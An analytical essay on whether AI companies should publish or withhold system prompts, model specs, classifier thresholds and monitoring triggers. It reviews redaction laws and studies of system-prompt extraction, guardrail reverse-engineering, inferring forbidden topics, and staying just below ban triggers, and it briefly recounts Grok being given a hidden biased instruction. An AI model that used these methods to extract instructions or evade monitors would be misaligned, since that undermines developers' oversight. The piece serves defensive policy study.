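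Randomly varied checks fit Kerckhoffs's principle most closely, because the company can publish the method and keep only the number drawn secret. Suppose a company always reviews an account after 20 blocked requests in a day. It could instead publish a range of 10 to 30 and secretly draw each account's limit from that range every day, with every number equally likely. An attacker who stops at 19 would then have a 10 in 21 chance of triggering a review, and would have to stop at nine to be safe. However, some innocent users would also get a low limit and face a review sooner.

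Random checks are better at detecting attackers than at blocking them. If a service picked one of three classifiers at random for each message, and an attack could get past only one of them, the attacker could keep resending it and would succeed after three tries on average. With random reviews, each extra try raises the attacker's risk of being caught. If reviewers read one in twenty sensitive conversations at random, there would be a 79% chance that they read at least one from an attacker who needed thirty. The reviewer would still have to recognise that conversation as harmful, and the company would have to justify reading innocent people's conversations.

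### A test for a legitimate secret

Petitcolas concludes from Kerckhoffs's second and third requirements that any secret in a security system is a potential source of failure, so designers should keep secrets to a minimum and make them easy to replace. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their introduction to a reprint of Kerckhoffs's text, Gantmann and Akhawe observe that people often forget the part about replacement.

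A safeguard should depend on a secret only if the secret is small and the developer can replace it. For AI, the loss of the secret should also be survivable, because a developer who does not know it has leaked will not know to replace it.

A secret is small if few people or systems need to hold it and the developer can specify exactly what it is. It is replaceable if the developer can change it without retraining the model or redesigning the product, and if the new version does not share the old one's weakness. Its loss is survivable if other safeguards can prevent serious harm until the developer notices the leak and replaces the secret. This last condition is stricter than any Kerckhoffs set for a key, since an enemy who obtains a cipher key can read every message sent with it.

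Held-out test questions meet all three conditions, as long as the developer regularly writes new ones. The random draws that decide which accounts to review also meet them, because each draw matters only for a day. A fixed trigger is small and easy to change, but the company can survive a leak only if it has other ways to catch someone who stays just below the trigger.

A system prompt is harder to classify as either a key or part of the system. A developer can rewrite it in an afternoon, but it goes into every conversation, and if the old wording failed because the model doesn't reliably follow prompts, new wording may fail too. A detailed refusal policy is less like a key. It may run to many pages, the people who train and test the model need to read it, and changing what the model has learned from it takes further training.

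A company may still withhold a document that fails the test, as long as it treats the secrecy only as Bellovin's extra hurdle. It should build its safeguards on the assumption that attackers have read the document. It can check them before release by giving its own testers the full text and seeing whether the safeguards hold.

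## The case for publishing the rules and withholding selected parts

A company can publish most of its AI's instructions and black out the passages that people could use to do harm. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by forecasters who worry about superintelligent AI, proposes this for system prompts and model specs.

### The AI Futures proposal

The group wrote the essay after Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed a rogue employee and published Grok's system prompt. By Grok's account, someone had added an instruction to treat the claim as real and to reflect it even in unrelated answers. The essay cautions that Grok may have made this up. It also mentions a theory that the instruction came through a separate tool, in which case publishing the prompt would not have exposed it.

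The AI Futures Project argues that the system prompt is the easiest place for an impulsive owner or a rogue employee to bias a model, because retraining can take weeks or months. If the prompt is public, everyone can see the change. A more patient company could build the bias into training instead, so the group also wants companies to publish their model specs. It doesn't ask for the training material, which includes thousands of questions and answers, because it thinks companies couldn't cope with releasing it all and campaigners couldn't cope with reading it. The group finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's specs boring, which it considers the best possible result. It also wants governments to consider requiring publication. It argues that a requirement in one large market could be enough, since companies that had to be transparent there would have to be transparent everywhere.

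The proposal makes an exception for passages that are dangerous in themselves. A spec may have to say which bomb-related topics a model can discuss, so that the model explains the history of the Manhattan Project without teaching anyone to build a bomb. A future spec might also name techniques that the model must never mention, such as a far cheaper way to make a nuclear weapon described in an obscure paper. The spec would then collect the most dangerous methods in one place, and the group accepts that publishing them would be unwise. It would let the company black out the list if the company explained why and gave people reason to trust the redaction.

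The essay includes a sample notice to print in place of the list. According to the notice, the missing passage lists secret and dangerous bomb-making techniques, and an outside body, the fictional Union of Concerned Bomb Scientists, has checked the list, considers it useful for the model's values and found no "extraneous instructions that should alarm the public".

Readers lose very little in this example. They still know that the model must not teach the techniques, and they know what kind of text is missing. An attacker would gain a great deal from the full text, because the list would be useful even if no jailbreak ever worked on the model. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore doesn't count against hiding the list, because the principle applies to the design of a security system, and the list is part of what the system protects.

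Only weapons specialists can tell whether the techniques belong on the list, but anyone allowed to read it could see whether it also contained an order to obey the chief executive. The company could therefore add reviewers whom its critics trust. The AI Futures Project considers one of Anthropic's arrangements even more secure, because the nuclear scientists who test Anthropic's models don't tell the company what they are testing for. This arrangement only works for testing, because a company can't write a rule about techniques that nobody has described to it.

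### Which parts to publish

Most passages are less clear-cut than the bomb list. For each part of an instruction set, the table shows what an attacker would gain from reading it, what the public would lose if the company hid it, and what the company could reasonably do.

| Part | What an attacker would gain | What the public would lose | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and whom the model obeys | Almost nothing, unless the model accepts unproven claims of identity | The chance to spot a bias or a dangerous loyalty | Publish |
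| Refusal topics | The rough position of the line, which ordinary use also reveals | A way to tell intended refusals from faults or censorship | Publish |
| Examples near the line | A finer idea of which details matter | The clearest evidence of what a general rule means | Publish most; describe the dangerous ones in general terms |
| Hazardous technical detail | The dangerous knowledge itself | Very little, if the rule stays public | Withhold |
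| Tool descriptions | A list of functions to misuse | Knowledge of what the system can do and which data it can reach | Publish the functions; withhold internal addresses |
| Classifier rules and thresholds | Help with rewording requests and building a practice copy | A way to check what the filter blocks | Publish categories and error rates; withhold the rest |
| Monitoring and ban triggers | A way to stay just below the limit | Knowledge of what can cost someone an account | Publish the grounds; withhold the numbers |
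| Held-out test prompts | Little against the live service | A way to repeat the company's tests | Withhold; let outsiders run the tests |
| Credentials | Direct access | Nothing | Withhold |

A published list of refusal topics can be quite specific without becoming a manual. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), for example, lists stages of weapons work, including planning an attack and getting around controls on supplies. xAI chose these stages with outside specialists, including the research organisation RAND. The public can compare what xAI's filters block with what the list covers. If users found the filters blocking criticism of xAI's owner, they could point out that the company had never announced such a restriction.

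Deciding whether to publish borderline examples is harder, because the precision that makes them useful to the public also makes them useful to attackers. OpenAI includes fairly few examples in its Model Spec and picks the most informative ones. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI marks an answer as wrong if it dwells on whether such a company is ethical. Readers learn far more from this example than they would from a general rule against being judgemental, and it doesn't help someone planning an attack. But if a company published two nearly identical questions about a toxin, only one of which the model should answer, an attacker could see which detail to leave out. The company could publish its examples about politics, health and business in full, and summarise those about weapons.

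Chan classes tool descriptions as operational details, separate from a description of intended behaviour, but they can still matter to users. The Grok prompt that xAI published mentions tools for analysing people's profiles on X and the files they upload, which a user might well want to know before uploading a contract. An attacker could use the same list to decide which tool to target with a prompt injection. The company can leave out internal database names and server addresses, which would help the attacker further without telling the user anything useful. OWASP advises putting the limits on each tool in ordinary software anyway.

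With classifiers, the public mostly needs to know what the filter blocks and how often it makes mistakes. A company can disclose both without publishing the detailed definitions or the threshold. xAI partly does this. Its internal test contains both harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but its published target covers only how many restricted questions its models answer. A chemistry teacher would also want to know how many harmless questions the models refuse. Publishing that figure would give attackers almost no help.

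A monitoring rule combines a reason for acting against an account with a number that triggers the action. A company that hides both could close its critics' accounts and blame a secret safety rule. A company could instead announce that it suspends people who repeatedly seek help with weapons, but withhold the number of attempts that triggers a suspension. This would heed Chan's warning about publishing monitoring metrics. Suspended users would learn the reason and could appeal, and an outside auditor could check a sample of the suspensions.

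The developer's own training is a bigger threat to held-out tests than attackers are. If the private questions become public, a company might train its model on them, by accident or on purpose, and the scores would rise without the model becoming any safer. The questions pass the three-part test for a legitimate secret, but hiding them makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the company's tests. One solution is to have two sets of tests, one public and one private. OpenAI has released a small set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, and it also uses more targeted tests. xAI similarly combines public tests with an internal one. An independent laboratory could run the private questions and report the results.

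### Loyalty, politics and the owner's interests

The security case for secrecy is weakest for instructions about whose interests a model serves. Suppose a rule requires a model to play down criticism of its owner. Someone who wants help with a weapon gains nothing by reading the rule, because it doesn't reveal the limits on dangerous help, which excuse would work or what the company monitors. But keeping the rule secret deprives the public of its best chance to notice the bias, since each slanted answer may look ordinary.

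The AI Futures Project describes two real cases. In the year before the South Africa incident, someone instructed Grok not to mention xAI owner Elon Musk's role in spreading misinformation. In its prompt for Gemini's image generator, Google asked for people of different genders and ethnicities, which led the system to draw Black Vikings and Nazi soldiers. Google also instructed the model not to reveal these guidelines. None of these instructions had anything to do with stopping attackers. If Google had published its guidelines, someone might have asked how they would affect historical pictures.

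Advertising raises the same problem. The group imagines a user who asks ChatGPT for reassurance when feeling sad and gets a recommendation for a branded antidepressant. It doesn't expect anything that blatant, but it would be more confident if it could read the prompt and the spec. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Publishing the prompt would let people check part of that commitment, and a company could hardly justify hiding a sales instruction as protection against attacks.

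Rules about obedience matter more as AI becomes more powerful. The AI Futures Project runs war games in which factions compete for control of superintelligent systems, and the crisis sometimes depends on the wording of the spec. One version might require the AI to obey the chief executive even when that conflicts with its usual ethics. Another might let the company direct the AI on business matters, but only through normal procedures and never when an order is illegal or unethical. If people could read the first version in advance, they could object to it.

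An attacker who read the first version could pretend to be the chief executive. But attackers would probably try that anyway, and a model that believed them without proof would be unsafe even if the rule were secret. The company should tie the executive's authority to a credential and keep only the credential secret.

A few political instructions contain details worth hiding. For example, a company might give its model a list of signs of a foreign propaganda campaign, and propagandists who read the list could avoid those signs. The company can withhold the list and still publish the rule that the model must not help covert campaigns, whichever side they support. It has no comparable reason to hide an instruction to favour one political side.

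US policy on government purchases also treats hidden political instructions as a problem. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out the White House budget office's rules for federal agencies buying language models. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless those judgements are prompted by the user or "readily accessible to the end user". The rules may therefore allow a political instruction if the user can see it.

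### What OpenAI leaves out

In March 2026, OpenAI described its Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it covers how the model should behave and leaves out much of how OpenAI achieves this. For example, it omits exact training recipes and internal token formats, which are conventions for marking up text inside the system. OpenAI says it omits such details because they may change while the intended behaviour stays the same.

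The spec also covers only the model, so it leaves out product features such as memory, as well as monitoring and enforcement. It does not fully describe OpenAI's training systems or every distinction in its internal policies, because the company wants to keep the main decisions understandable.

None of these reasons is about security. OpenAI says in the same passage that it believes in several layers of defence, but it doesn't claim that keeping the omitted text private strengthens them. It may have security or commercial reasons that it hasn't mentioned. But by its own account, OpenAI left most of the missing material out to keep the spec short and stable, so its example is weak evidence that a spec must be incomplete to be safe.

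OpenAI's general list of omissions also gives readers less information than the notice in the AI Futures example. Someone reading the section on medical advice can't tell from the list whether an internal policy adds to that section. OpenAI does, however, want the public text to be "fully consistent with our intended model behavior", which is a useful limit on internal policies. An internal policy could then make a published rule more precise, for instance by specifying which questions about doses count as dangerous, but it could not reverse the rule by, say, telling the model to refuse every question about a competitor's drug.

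### What the law lets companies withhold

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes a redaction rule for developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model.

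A developer may redact these documents where "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The wording is unchanged in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

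California requires a company to give a reason for its redactions and keep a full copy, but the redaction clause doesn't require the company to show that copy to anyone. The publication duties also don't cover model specs or system prompts. The transparency report must state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, which a company can do without publishing any instructions.

Lawmakers would also need to change the clause before they could safely use it for instruction sets. It lets companies withhold text solely because it is a trade secret, and a company might argue that an instruction to promote its own products qualifies. That rule makes sense for a cybersecurity plan, but in an instruction set it could protect the kind of instruction that the public has most reason to see.

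New York has adopted almost the same clause. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer may redact on the same grounds but must give the same kind of explanation and keep the unredacted information for five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

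An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and let the state's attorney general and homeland security division see the full text on request, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law replaced this protocol with a framework like California's. The new redaction clause gives officials no right to see the full text, so they lose a way to check whether a company's reasons for redacting are true. The state's new AI office can make its own rules, so it may still ask for more access. The federal government could also challenge both the New York and California laws. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls them possible "prime targets" of an executive order that directs federal agencies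 to contest state AI laws.

The European Union relies more on officials. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company that signs the safety chapter must give the AI Office "(unredacted) access" to its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. By the time the company puts a model on the market, it must normally also provide a report on the model "without redactions, unless they are required by national security laws". The measure on these reports does not require the company to explain such redactions. The company cannot withhold either document from the Office on grounds of commercial secrecy, though EU confidentiality rules cover what the Office receives.

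The public gets much less under the code, because signatories commit to publishing only summarised versions of the framework and the model reports, and only "as necessary". The code is still the only one of these texts that requires companies to disclose the instructions themselves, though only to the AI Office. The safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Under a separate chapter, signatories must keep their model documentation for at least ten years after release, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

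US federal purchasing guidance contains no redaction clause of this kind. It doesn't require vendors to justify what they withhold or to keep an unredacted copy. Vought tells agencies that, where practicable, they should not compel a vendor to disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model). Agencies must ask for basic documents such as the acceptable use policy. If they need more, they may ask for system-level prompts and the types of output that safety filters restrict. The vendor gives all this to the agency, not the public. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

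The budget office evidently considers a model's weights more sensitive than its prompt. It also lets agencies ask which types of output a filter blocks, without mentioning the filter's threshold. This is close to the division suggested in the table above.

### Hiding a loyalty behind a redaction

Redaction lets the company decide what others may see, even though the company itself may need oversight. A chief executive who wanted a model to be secretly loyal to them could redact that instruction and label it a list of weapons techniques. California's redaction clause would not expose this, because nobody outside the company has to read the unredacted copy. The executive might not even need to redact anything, because they could leave the loyalty out of the spec.

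The AI Futures Project answers that ordinary corporate law deals with lies. Car makers could lie about emissions and food companies about calories, but most are honest about most things, because regulators, investors, journalists and customers punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence. The group also wants laws that protect and reward whistleblowers. If a company published one spec and secretly trained its model on another, an employee could report it, and the company would face at least securities fraud charges.

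This reply works better if redaction notices are specific. A company that leaves out a passage without comment has not lied. If it states that the passage lists dangerous techniques and contains no other instructions, a single employee could prove the claim false. The notice "removed for safety reasons" could cover almost anything. California lets a company give a vaguer description when a full one would itself be dangerous. That is sensible for weapons, but it also gives a dishonest company some room to mislead.

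Whistleblowers can help only if someone knows the secret and is willing to report it. If AI replaces employees, as Forethought fears, there will be fewer people to report a plot. The AI Futures Project also considers a chief executive who rewrites the spec after gaining control of a superintelligent system. The project hopes the system would refuse, because its earlier spec told it to obey the law, but that depends on the earlier training having worked.

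Technical checks could make outside reviewers more useful. Chan suggests that developers could use signed evidence from their hardware to prove that the live system prompt matches the published one, though this might slow the system down. If part of the prompt is secret, the company could publish a hash, a short code computed from the full text that changes if anyone alters a word. Reviewers who had read the hidden passage could compute the same code, and the signed evidence could show that the live prompt produced it. The public would then know that the model was receiving the text the reviewers had approved. These checks would not reveal a loyalty the model had learned in training or an instruction that reached the model through a separate tool.

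A company could choose friendly experts as reviewers and pay them well. Government officials wouldn't depend on the company for their income, but the head of state they serve may be the one seeking power. Having several reviewers from institutions that don't answer to each other would make it harder for either a company or a government to control the result.

### Misleading readers with a partial text

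Even an honest redaction can mislead readers. Suppose a company publishes a rule that its model gives balanced answers about elections, but withholds a paragraph that makes an exception for one country. Someone who had read only the published rule might trust the model more than someone who had read nothing. The same risk exists when the published text has no visible redactions. Anthropic, for example, publishes one version of its core prompt and runs other versions that readers can't see.

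A company can reduce this risk by marking each omission where it occurs and stating which published rule it affects. It can also let hidden text make a public rule more precise but never reverse it, a limit implied by OpenAI's promise of consistency. Outside reviewers could check this by comparing the hidden and public texts. They would reject the hidden exception for one country but accept a hidden list of dangerous techniques.

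Existing law covers only part of the problem. A California bill bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for the largest developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. A spec that misled people about political balance or advertising would normally fall outside this ban, so challengers would have to rely on more general laws against deception.

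Disclosure rules can also change what companies write. Chan worries that if developers have to show how well their models follow a spec, they may make its rules vague or leave out the difficult ones. A duty to justify each redaction could have a similar effect, because a company might move an awkward rule into an internal policy or a classifier's instructions, which a law that named only the model spec would not cover. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to require disclosure of any instruction about whom the model serves or which views it favours, whichever document contains it.

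## Whether hidden instructions stay hidden

Keeping instructions secret slows attackers only while they have no other way to learn what the instructions say. Attackers can try to get the model to output its hidden instructions, which is called extraction, or they can infer the rules from what the model refuses. The easier these methods are, the less publishing the instructions helps attackers.

### How often extraction works

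Earlier studies of system prompt extraction covered at most a few hundred applications, usually on one platform. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 1,200 applications, 200 from each of six commercial platforms. One of these was OpenAI's GPT Store, where outside developers offer chatbots built on OpenAI's models. The researchers tried publicly known attacks on the applications, repeating each attack ten times. They found that 1,064 applications, or 89%, leaked their system prompts, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% across platforms.

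Yang and colleagues asked the developers they could reach to confirm the leaks. For the rest, they counted a leak if the same content came back in at least seven of ten attempts and two researchers agreed that it was genuine. A model could invent the same text repeatedly, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

Most of the leaked text was about the product's task. Only 0.8% of the leaking applications, eight or nine of them, exposed rules for resisting jailbreaks and conditions for refusing requests, so the results are a better guide to ordinary applications than to the safety rules of a company like Anthropic. Another 1.6% of the leaking applications exposed access secrets. A popular travel planner, for example, had the key to a paid mapping service in its prompt, although OWASP tells developers to keep such secrets out of prompts.

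Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, used an automated agent to try to extract the hidden prompts of 41 commercially available models, with up to 20 attempts on each, and counted all 41 as successes. Closed models took 4.8 conversational turns on average, while versions modified by hobbyists and other outsiders took 1.3. But the researchers generally had no original prompts to compare with the results, so they counted an extraction as successful if different attempts produced similar text. They checked one prompt, for Anthropic's coding agent, against a copy recovered from its software, and the two were very close in meaning (0.94 out of 1).

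But consistent answers can still be wrong. About 27% of the models in this test named the wrong developer when describing themselves. Zheng and colleagues also reached the models through a programming interface, where the prompts that Anthropic writes for its own apps don't apply. Some of the recovered "instructions" may therefore describe habits the models learned in training.

Extraction is also harder from some products than these totals suggest. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, found that existing methods do worse on long, structured prompts and on products that show users only the final output.

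### How well defences work

The simplest defence is to tell the model to keep its instructions secret. About 52% of the leaking applications in Yang and colleagues' study included such a warning. Warnings may have been more common among the applications that didn't leak, so this figure alone doesn't show that they are useless. Zheng and colleagues tested warnings directly on four leading models. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the extracted text by 6.0%, and one that described known types of attack reduced it by 18.4%.

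Stronger defences can make a product less useful. Yang and colleagues compared several defences on three small open models, measuring how much of the prompt leaked and how well the models answered ordinary questions. Their own method keeps the readable prompt and adds a string of learned numbers that directs the model's attention to the warning.

| Defence | Leakage (1 is best, 10 is worst) | Quality of ordinary answers (10 is best) |
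|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | 5.3–7.1 | 6.0–7.6 |
| A filter that checks answers for leaks | 2.5–5.9 | 4.0–5.6 |
| Learned numbers in place of the readable prompt | 1.1–2.0 | 4.0–5.3 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 1.4–2.1 | 6.3–7.1 |

Yang and colleagues also tested their method against a simulated attacker who could compare each result with the real prompt and keep the best, which no real attacker could do. After 90 rounds, the attacker had recovered much of the prompt's meaning but little of its exact wording. Lacking the exact wording would hinder someone who wanted to practise attacks on a copy of the service, but someone who only wanted to know the refusal rules could manage with a paraphrase.

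Training can help too. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained the small model GPT-5-Mini to follow higher-ranking instructions over conflicting lower-ranking ones. Its success rate against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. In tests where the model had to guard a password, the trained version scored between 0.99 and 1.00, but the original had already scored at least 0.98. A password is easier to guard than a system prompt because it is short and the model never needs to use it in an answer, whereas a system prompt affects every answer.

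The best results came from monitoring a series of messages. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for related questions within a session, since each one may seem harmless alone. Against two adaptive attacks, it held exact leaks to at most 1% and partial leaks to between 1% and 9%. It wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless traffic. Nayan and colleagues did not test attackers who spread their questions across several accounts, which a well-funded group could easily do. They also don't claim their monitor guarantees confidentiality.

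A company could probably slow a casual user's attempts to extract the instructions by combining these defences. The company would still be unwise to rely on the secrecy of text that goes into every conversation, particularly if attackers need to succeed only once.

### The leak of Claude's character document

In late 2025, Richard Weiss recovered an internal Anthropic document that was not in any system prompt. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) describes how Weiss was extracting the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 on its release day when the model produced a section called "soul_overview". Weiss knew that Claude models sometimes invent parts of their prompts, so he regenerated the response ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthetical remark.

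The full text ran to about 14,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and described the character and values Anthropic wanted Claude to have. Its security instructions included being sceptical when automated messages claimed special permissions and watching for prompt injection. Weiss posted his findings on the forum LessWrong, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*.

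By 2 December 2025, Amanda Askell of Anthropic had confirmed that the document was real and that the company had trained Claude on it. She said the recovered versions weren't always accurate, but most were "pretty faithful". She was still revising the document, and Anthropic intended to release the full version soon. The leak therefore took away Anthropic's control over the timing, though perhaps not over the decision to publish. On 21 January 2026, the company released the finished constitution for anyone to use for any purpose. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) gives its length as over 35,000 tokens.

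Claude had learned the text in training well enough to recite most of it, so a company that trains a model on a detailed refusal policy may run the same risk, even if it never puts the policy in a prompt. Without retraining the model, the company could only try to block the text when it appeared in an answer.

### Working out the rules from refusals

An attacker can also learn what a model refuses without recovering any of its instructions. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works on Tulu-3-8B, a small model whose safety training data is public. The data covers 36 topics that the model should refuse or handle with care, including fraud and harmless matters such as requests for the model's personal preferences.

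Their automated search proposed topics, asked the model for help with each, and counted a topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half the time. It found 31 of the 36 topics within 1,000 prompts according to the abstract, but the results table adds up to 30. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28. Both methods found all 16 topics in the categories covering harmful language, malicious uses, misinformation, privacy, safety and social impact. The topics they missed were mostly harmless, such as a user sharing a dream.

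Asking directly worked less well on a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, because it missed refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that the automated search found. The search can therefore help people detect hidden censorship as well as help attackers. However, it finds topics without showing exactly which questions the model refuses within each one. An attacker who learned that a model refuses some questions about toxins would still have to find out which ones.

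The form of a refusal can also hint at what caused it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes error messages and standard replies, which probably come from a separate filter, from refusals the model writes itself, which probably come from training. An attacker could use the difference to guess which safeguard to try to bypass.

Some refusals include a reason. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports one set of tests in which 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals cited length. Anyone who treated every refusal as evidence of a forbidden topic would have been wrong about most of them. Inferring hidden rules from refusals therefore takes some care, but an attacker can rule out length as the cause by asking a shorter version of the question.

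### Which parts resist both methods

Classifier thresholds and monitoring triggers are outside the model's context, the text it works from when it answers. Users can't extract them from the model, provided the company also keeps them out of the model's training data. If a user persuaded the model to state a threshold, the number would be a guess.

A classifier's behavior is easier to infer, because users can see what it blocks. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, closely imitated the filtering decisions of three commercial systems, including ChatGPT, for less than $85 in usage fees. An attacker with a good imitation has little need for the real threshold. The developer can make the imitation less accurate by changing the classifier, but the attacker can then build a new one.

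Monitoring triggers are harder to infer because the service doesn't have to show users how close they are to a review. A ban still reveals some information about them. If a company automatically suspended every account at its twentieth blocked request, an attacker could learn the limit by getting one account suspended. The attacker would learn much less from each ban if the limit varied from day to day and a person reviewed the account before suspending it.

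Held-out test questions and credentials also resist both methods, unless someone puts them in a prompt, as the travel planner's developer did with its mapping key. System prompts and refusal topics are much more exposed. The exact position of a refusal line is in between, since an attacker can find it but may need many attempts.

### When one attacker shares a discovery

Even if finding a rule takes a lot of work, only one person may have to do it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that finding a rule takes 200 attempts and using it in an attack takes another 50. A lone attacker needs 250 attempts if the rule is secret and 50 if it is public, so secrecy multiplies the work by five.

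Now suppose there are 1,000 attackers, and one finds the rule and shares it with the rest before they start searching. That person makes 250 attempts and the other 999 make 50 each, a total of 50,200. The average is 50.2, so secrecy costs each attacker only 0.2 extra attempts on average. With *N* attackers, the average is:

50 + 200 / *N*

Secrecy helps more when few attackers want the same rule. If only four attackers are interested, the average under secrecy is 100 attempts, twice the average under publication. It may therefore be more useful to hide a rule about an obscure laboratory method than one about song lyrics.

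The example depends on attackers sharing what they find. People do share system prompts, and Li and colleagues took some of their test material from public collections of leaked ones. Someone seeking help with a weapon has more reason to stay quiet, and Anthropic pays for reported jailbreaks, which gives other finders a reason to tell the company privately. But an attacker who never shares can still use what others post. Secrecy keeps its full value only if everyone who finds the rule keeps it to themselves, though it keeps some value if the news doesn't reach everyone. If 300 of the other 999 attackers never heard about the discovery and had to search for themselves, the average would rise to 110.2 attempts.

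Changing hidden rules often can also make it less useful for attackers to share what they find. Suppose attackers need two weeks to find a rule and pass it on. If the company changes the rule every four weeks, attackers can use each discovery for about two weeks, but if it changes the rule every week, each discovery is out of date before it reaches anyone else. This works only for secrets that are easy to replace, such as a monitoring limit, and not for a ban on helping with biological weapons, which has to mean much the same thing in every version.

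Bans make the search harder. If the company suspends an account after 20 blocked requests, and all 200 attempts in the search are blocked, the attacker needs ten accounts. Most people would give up, but one attacker may still find the secret. If each of the 1,000 attackers independently has a one in 1,000 chance of finishing the search, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The company would have to reduce each attacker's chance to about one in 10,000 to lower that to 10%.

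All these calculations assume that an attacker who knows the rule can skip the 200 attempts. If knowing the rule doesn't make attacks succeed more often, keeping it secret gives the developer no protection, even if nobody shares it.

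## Whether knowing the instructions makes attacks succeed more often

No published experiment appears to have randomly given some attackers a leading chatbot's safety instructions and compared their success rate with that of attackers who didn't get them. Several smaller studies have compared better-informed attackers with less-informed ones, and most found that knowledge helps. But these studies tested narrow products or single attack methods, so they are weak evidence of how much a published model spec would help someone attack Claude or ChatGPT.

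### Comparisons of informed and uninformed attackers

The closest test comes from Uber. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that keeps a company's AI agent to its job, for example by stopping a ride-booking assistant from giving medical advice. The classifier works from written lists of requests to allow or block. The researchers had six AI models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, attack it with three levels of information. At the lowest level, the attackers had the system's general architecture; at the next, they had the name of the model running the classifier and the structure of its prompt; and at the highest, they had the exact list of allowed requests. Attackers that failed at first could try again over several turns.

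The list of allowed requests helped the attackers most. When they had it, the classifier still blocked over 85% of attacks by the most capable model, compared with at least 90% in all the other conditions. If the true figures are close to those limits, the list raised the attackers' success rate by about half, from about 10% to about 15%. Attackers who already knew that a classifier was present gained nothing from also knowing which model ran it.

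Pal and colleagues don't report how many attacks they ran, so chance may explain some of that gap. The attacking models also refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks, because their own developers had trained them not to. An attacker without that training might succeed more often at every level.

The result fits the argument that attackers who know the exceptions to a system's rules can pretend to qualify for them. A list of allowed requests shows attackers which cover stories the system will accept, and it helped them more than technical facts about the system did. Pal and colleagues nevertheless published the lists from their experiments on four test agents, but they withheld the prompt that Uber uses in its live products, citing "security risks and proprietary details".

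IBM researchers Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on customer service in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*. Their simulated airline customer got an AI agent to break the airline's rules in 70% of runs, and in 55% when they removed the customer's component for studying the airline's policy. Both the customer and the agent ran on GPT-4o. With 20 tasks and four runs of each, that is 56 successes against 44, a difference just small enough to be due to chance.

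Extra attempts helped this attacker at least as much as studying the policy did. Without the component that studied the policy, the attacker succeeded at least once in four tries on 75% of the tasks, compared with a 70% success rate in a single try when it had that component. A company that hid its policy but allowed unlimited attempts would therefore have gained little.

An older study appears to show a larger effect. *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts* (2023) reports that an automated attack on an OpenAI model found a working jailbreak within two rounds 27% of the time when it had access to the system prompt, and never when it didn't.

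The IBM and GPT-4V studies both removed the system prompt from an attack designed to use it. This probably exaggerates how much the prompt helps attackers, because a real attacker without it would switch to a method that doesn't need one. A fair comparison would let attackers without the prompt use their best method.

Knowing small facts can also help an attacker. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 4.1% more often when the attacker knew the names of the user and the model, and slightly less often when the attacker guessed them wrongly. But these facts are names, and a company could publish every rule its model follows without revealing who its users are.

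Some tests of defences leave out informed attackers. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on a defence that rewrites each prompt before it reaches the model, distinguishes attackers who don't know about the defence, attackers who know it exists, and attackers who know its exact rule. The experiments cover only the first group, and the paper claims no robustness against the last. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) requires any claim of robustness to hold against an attacker who knows the defence. A developer who tests only against uninformed attackers can't tell how much of the protection comes from secrecy.

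### What attackers learn from an explained refusal

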